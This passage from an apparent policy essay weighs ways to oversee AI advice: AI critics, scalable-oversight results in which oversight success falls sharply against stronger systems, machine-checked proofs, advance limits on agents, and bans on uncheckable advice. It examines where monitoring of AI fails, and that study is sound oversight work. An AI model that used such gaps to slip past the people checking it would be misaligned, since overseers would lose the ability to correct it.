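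The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the two combinations where it didn't help, the judge tended to take the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

That second condition is a serious obstacle when the overseer cannot check the advice. A judge can test a critic's claim that a certain input will break a program by working through that input, but a minister has no similar way to test a claim that a forecast overestimates productivity growth in the 2030s. If the critic points out that the plan counts the same saving twice, though, the minister's staff can confirm that in an afternoon. Elasky and colleagues tested only subjects in which a program can verify the answer.

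In the benefits case, a critic could help officers choose which flagged claims to review closely. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and a critic objects to 60 percent of the wrong flags and 2 percent of the correct ones. It would object to 30 wrong flags and 19 correct ones. The agency might have time for officers to spend an hour on each of these 49 claims, even if it could not do so for all 1,000. If an hour is enough to settle each claim, the officers would correct 30 errors without clearing any dishonest claimants.

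Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk system, but they need not work unaided. The article refers to interface and interpretation tools, and Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity that technology may support. An officer can therefore probably use an AI critic while keeping the power to decide, but a critic could not replace either of the two people who must verify a biometric match.

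Someone then has to check the critic. If a provider sells it for assessing benefit claims, it is probably a high-risk system itself and needs its own human oversight. A second critic would need checking too. The agency can do without one if the first critic points to facts that an officer can verify, or if investigators have measured how often its objections are right. A critic built on the same model as the adviser may miss the same errors.

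*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. It measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 percent. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger than its overseer, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9 and 14 percent for three other oversight games. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still. These rates are too low for a finance ministry to rely on an AI checker alone.

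### Advice that comes with a proof

An overseer has little need to trust an AI checker when advice comes with a proof that an ordinary program can verify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, described earlier, is an example. Experts can prove properties of software in the same way, but the work is slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI systems that write such proofs could greatly reduce this work.

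Suppose an AI system proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An engineer who relies on this proof has to read the proven statement carefully, because it does not cover larger inputs or rule out wrong answers.

No law described so far requires AI advice to come in this form. Lawmakers could require it where the correct answer follows from precise rules. If a statute sets a benefit by formula, for example, the provider of a benefits calculator could prove that the calculator applies the formula correctly to every possible income.

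A fraud finding has no such form, because it depends on what a claimant did and knew, and the evidence consists of documents and witnesses. A proof could establish that the fraud tool never uses nationality as an input, but not that a particular claimant lied. For the same reason, nobody can prove from intercepted calls that a man belongs to an armed group.

Requiring proof could also lead providers to focus on properties they can prove. An agency might buy a tool with ten proven properties and pay too little attention to its error rate, which is not one of them.

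### Limits set in advance

People who cannot judge a recommendation may still be able to decide beforehand how much should depend on it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for AI agents, which take many small steps that nobody can review one by one. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes an agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which values should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a matter back. That person later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

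One example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines may be reasonable to decline, but over a week most of those meetings may be with students who need supervision. The research leader can see this pattern only by looking at the whole week, and can then add the students' priority to the agenda.

The same method suits advisory systems, although the paper does not cover them. A welfare agency could require an officer to speak to the claimant before a fraud flag stops a payment. It could also exclude disability benefits from the tool's scope, and suspend the tool if more than a tenth of the findings in a monthly sample turn out to be wrong. An officer can follow these rules without being able to judge whether a flag is correct.

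Baum and colleagues argue that oversight of this kind is compatible with Article 14, and that writing the agenda could be part of a deployer's duties under Article 26. They also argue that the person in charge owes an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

They concede that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can turn into oversight theater, with complete paperwork and little control. They also assume that one person is in charge, rather than an institution such as a ministry. Limits set in advance, like a veto, do little about errors that stay within the limits. If the advisory system also calculates the error rate that would trigger its suspension, even that limit depends on the system, so someone else should collect the error figures.

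### Barring uncheckable advice

Lawmakers could also forbid officials from using uncheckable advice as the main basis for certain decisions. France's 1978 law imposed a stricter rule on judges, and Wisconsin does not let a secret risk score determine whether someone goes to prison. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Green proposes banning some uses of algorithms and having people decide alone unless the agency can justify using an algorithm.

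People may make worse decisions if the advice is banned. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms often predict better than officials. If officials are wrong in 15 percent of 10,000 decisions and an advisory system in 5 percent, a ban that officials obey causes 1,000 extra mistakes, many of which would harm the people it was meant to protect.

A ban is easier to justify when someone could have planted errors in the system or when nobody knows its error rate, as with the opaque tools discussed earlier.

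A "main basis" test is hard to enforce, because an official who followed the system can write down other reasons afterwards or have the system write them. A presumption that heavy reliance amounts to automation, like the one the EDPS recommends, would at least make the agency produce its evidence.

A milder rule would let uncheckable advice settle a decision in only one direction. Officials could close a case because of a low fraud score, but could use a high score only to open an investigation. No household would lose its income because of a score, though some dishonest claimants would escape investigation. This seems better than a complete ban on such advice when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

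### What would help the minister

The AI Act's oversight rules and Article 22 of the GDPR do not cover the specialized forecasting system in the budget case, so parliament or the government would have to adopt any of these measures separately. The table shows what each measure would add.

| Measure | What the minister would know | What the minister could do |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on the ministry's own review | Whether staff endorse whichever plan they see | Stop treating their approval as a safeguard |
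| Independent second forecast | Where two forecasters disagree | Prepare for both outcomes |
| AI critic | Hidden assumptions and internal contradictions | Have staff verify specific objections |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the plan meets the debt limit under stated assumptions | Reject a plan that breaks the limit |
| Commitment in stages | Early results before the later stages begin | Change course at a lower cost |
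| Ban on using the plan as the main basis | Nothing new | Adopt only a plan that staff can defend independently |

Part of the second measure already exists. A 2013 EU regulation requires euro-area governments to base their budgets on macroeconomic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. This gives the minister another opinion on growth, though not on which taxes to choose. That opinion loses much of its value if the independent body uses the same AI system as the ministry.

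A proof could be useful to the minister even if the future growth rate is unknown. The system could prove that, in the ministry's model, debt stays below the legal limit for every growth rate between 0 and 3 percent. But nobody can prove that growth will stay in that range or that the model describes the economy.

Committing in stages would help most, because it does not require anyone to know at the start whether the plan is good. Suppose a plan has a 5 percent chance of being seriously wrong, and the government agrees to reopen it if revenue falls well short of the forecast after three years. Suppose also that 60 percent of bad plans would fall that short, as would 10 percent of sound ones because of recessions. Out of 1,000 such plans, the government would reopen 125, including 30 of the 50 bad ones, so 20 bad plans would continue without review instead of all 50. Because most of the reopened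 plans would be sound, the government should investigate a shortfall before deciding whether to abandon the plan.

The minister should leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last. A government can raise a fuel tax this year and lower it again in three years, but it cannot easily reopen a hospital after the staff have left or take back a pension promise that people have planned their retirement around.
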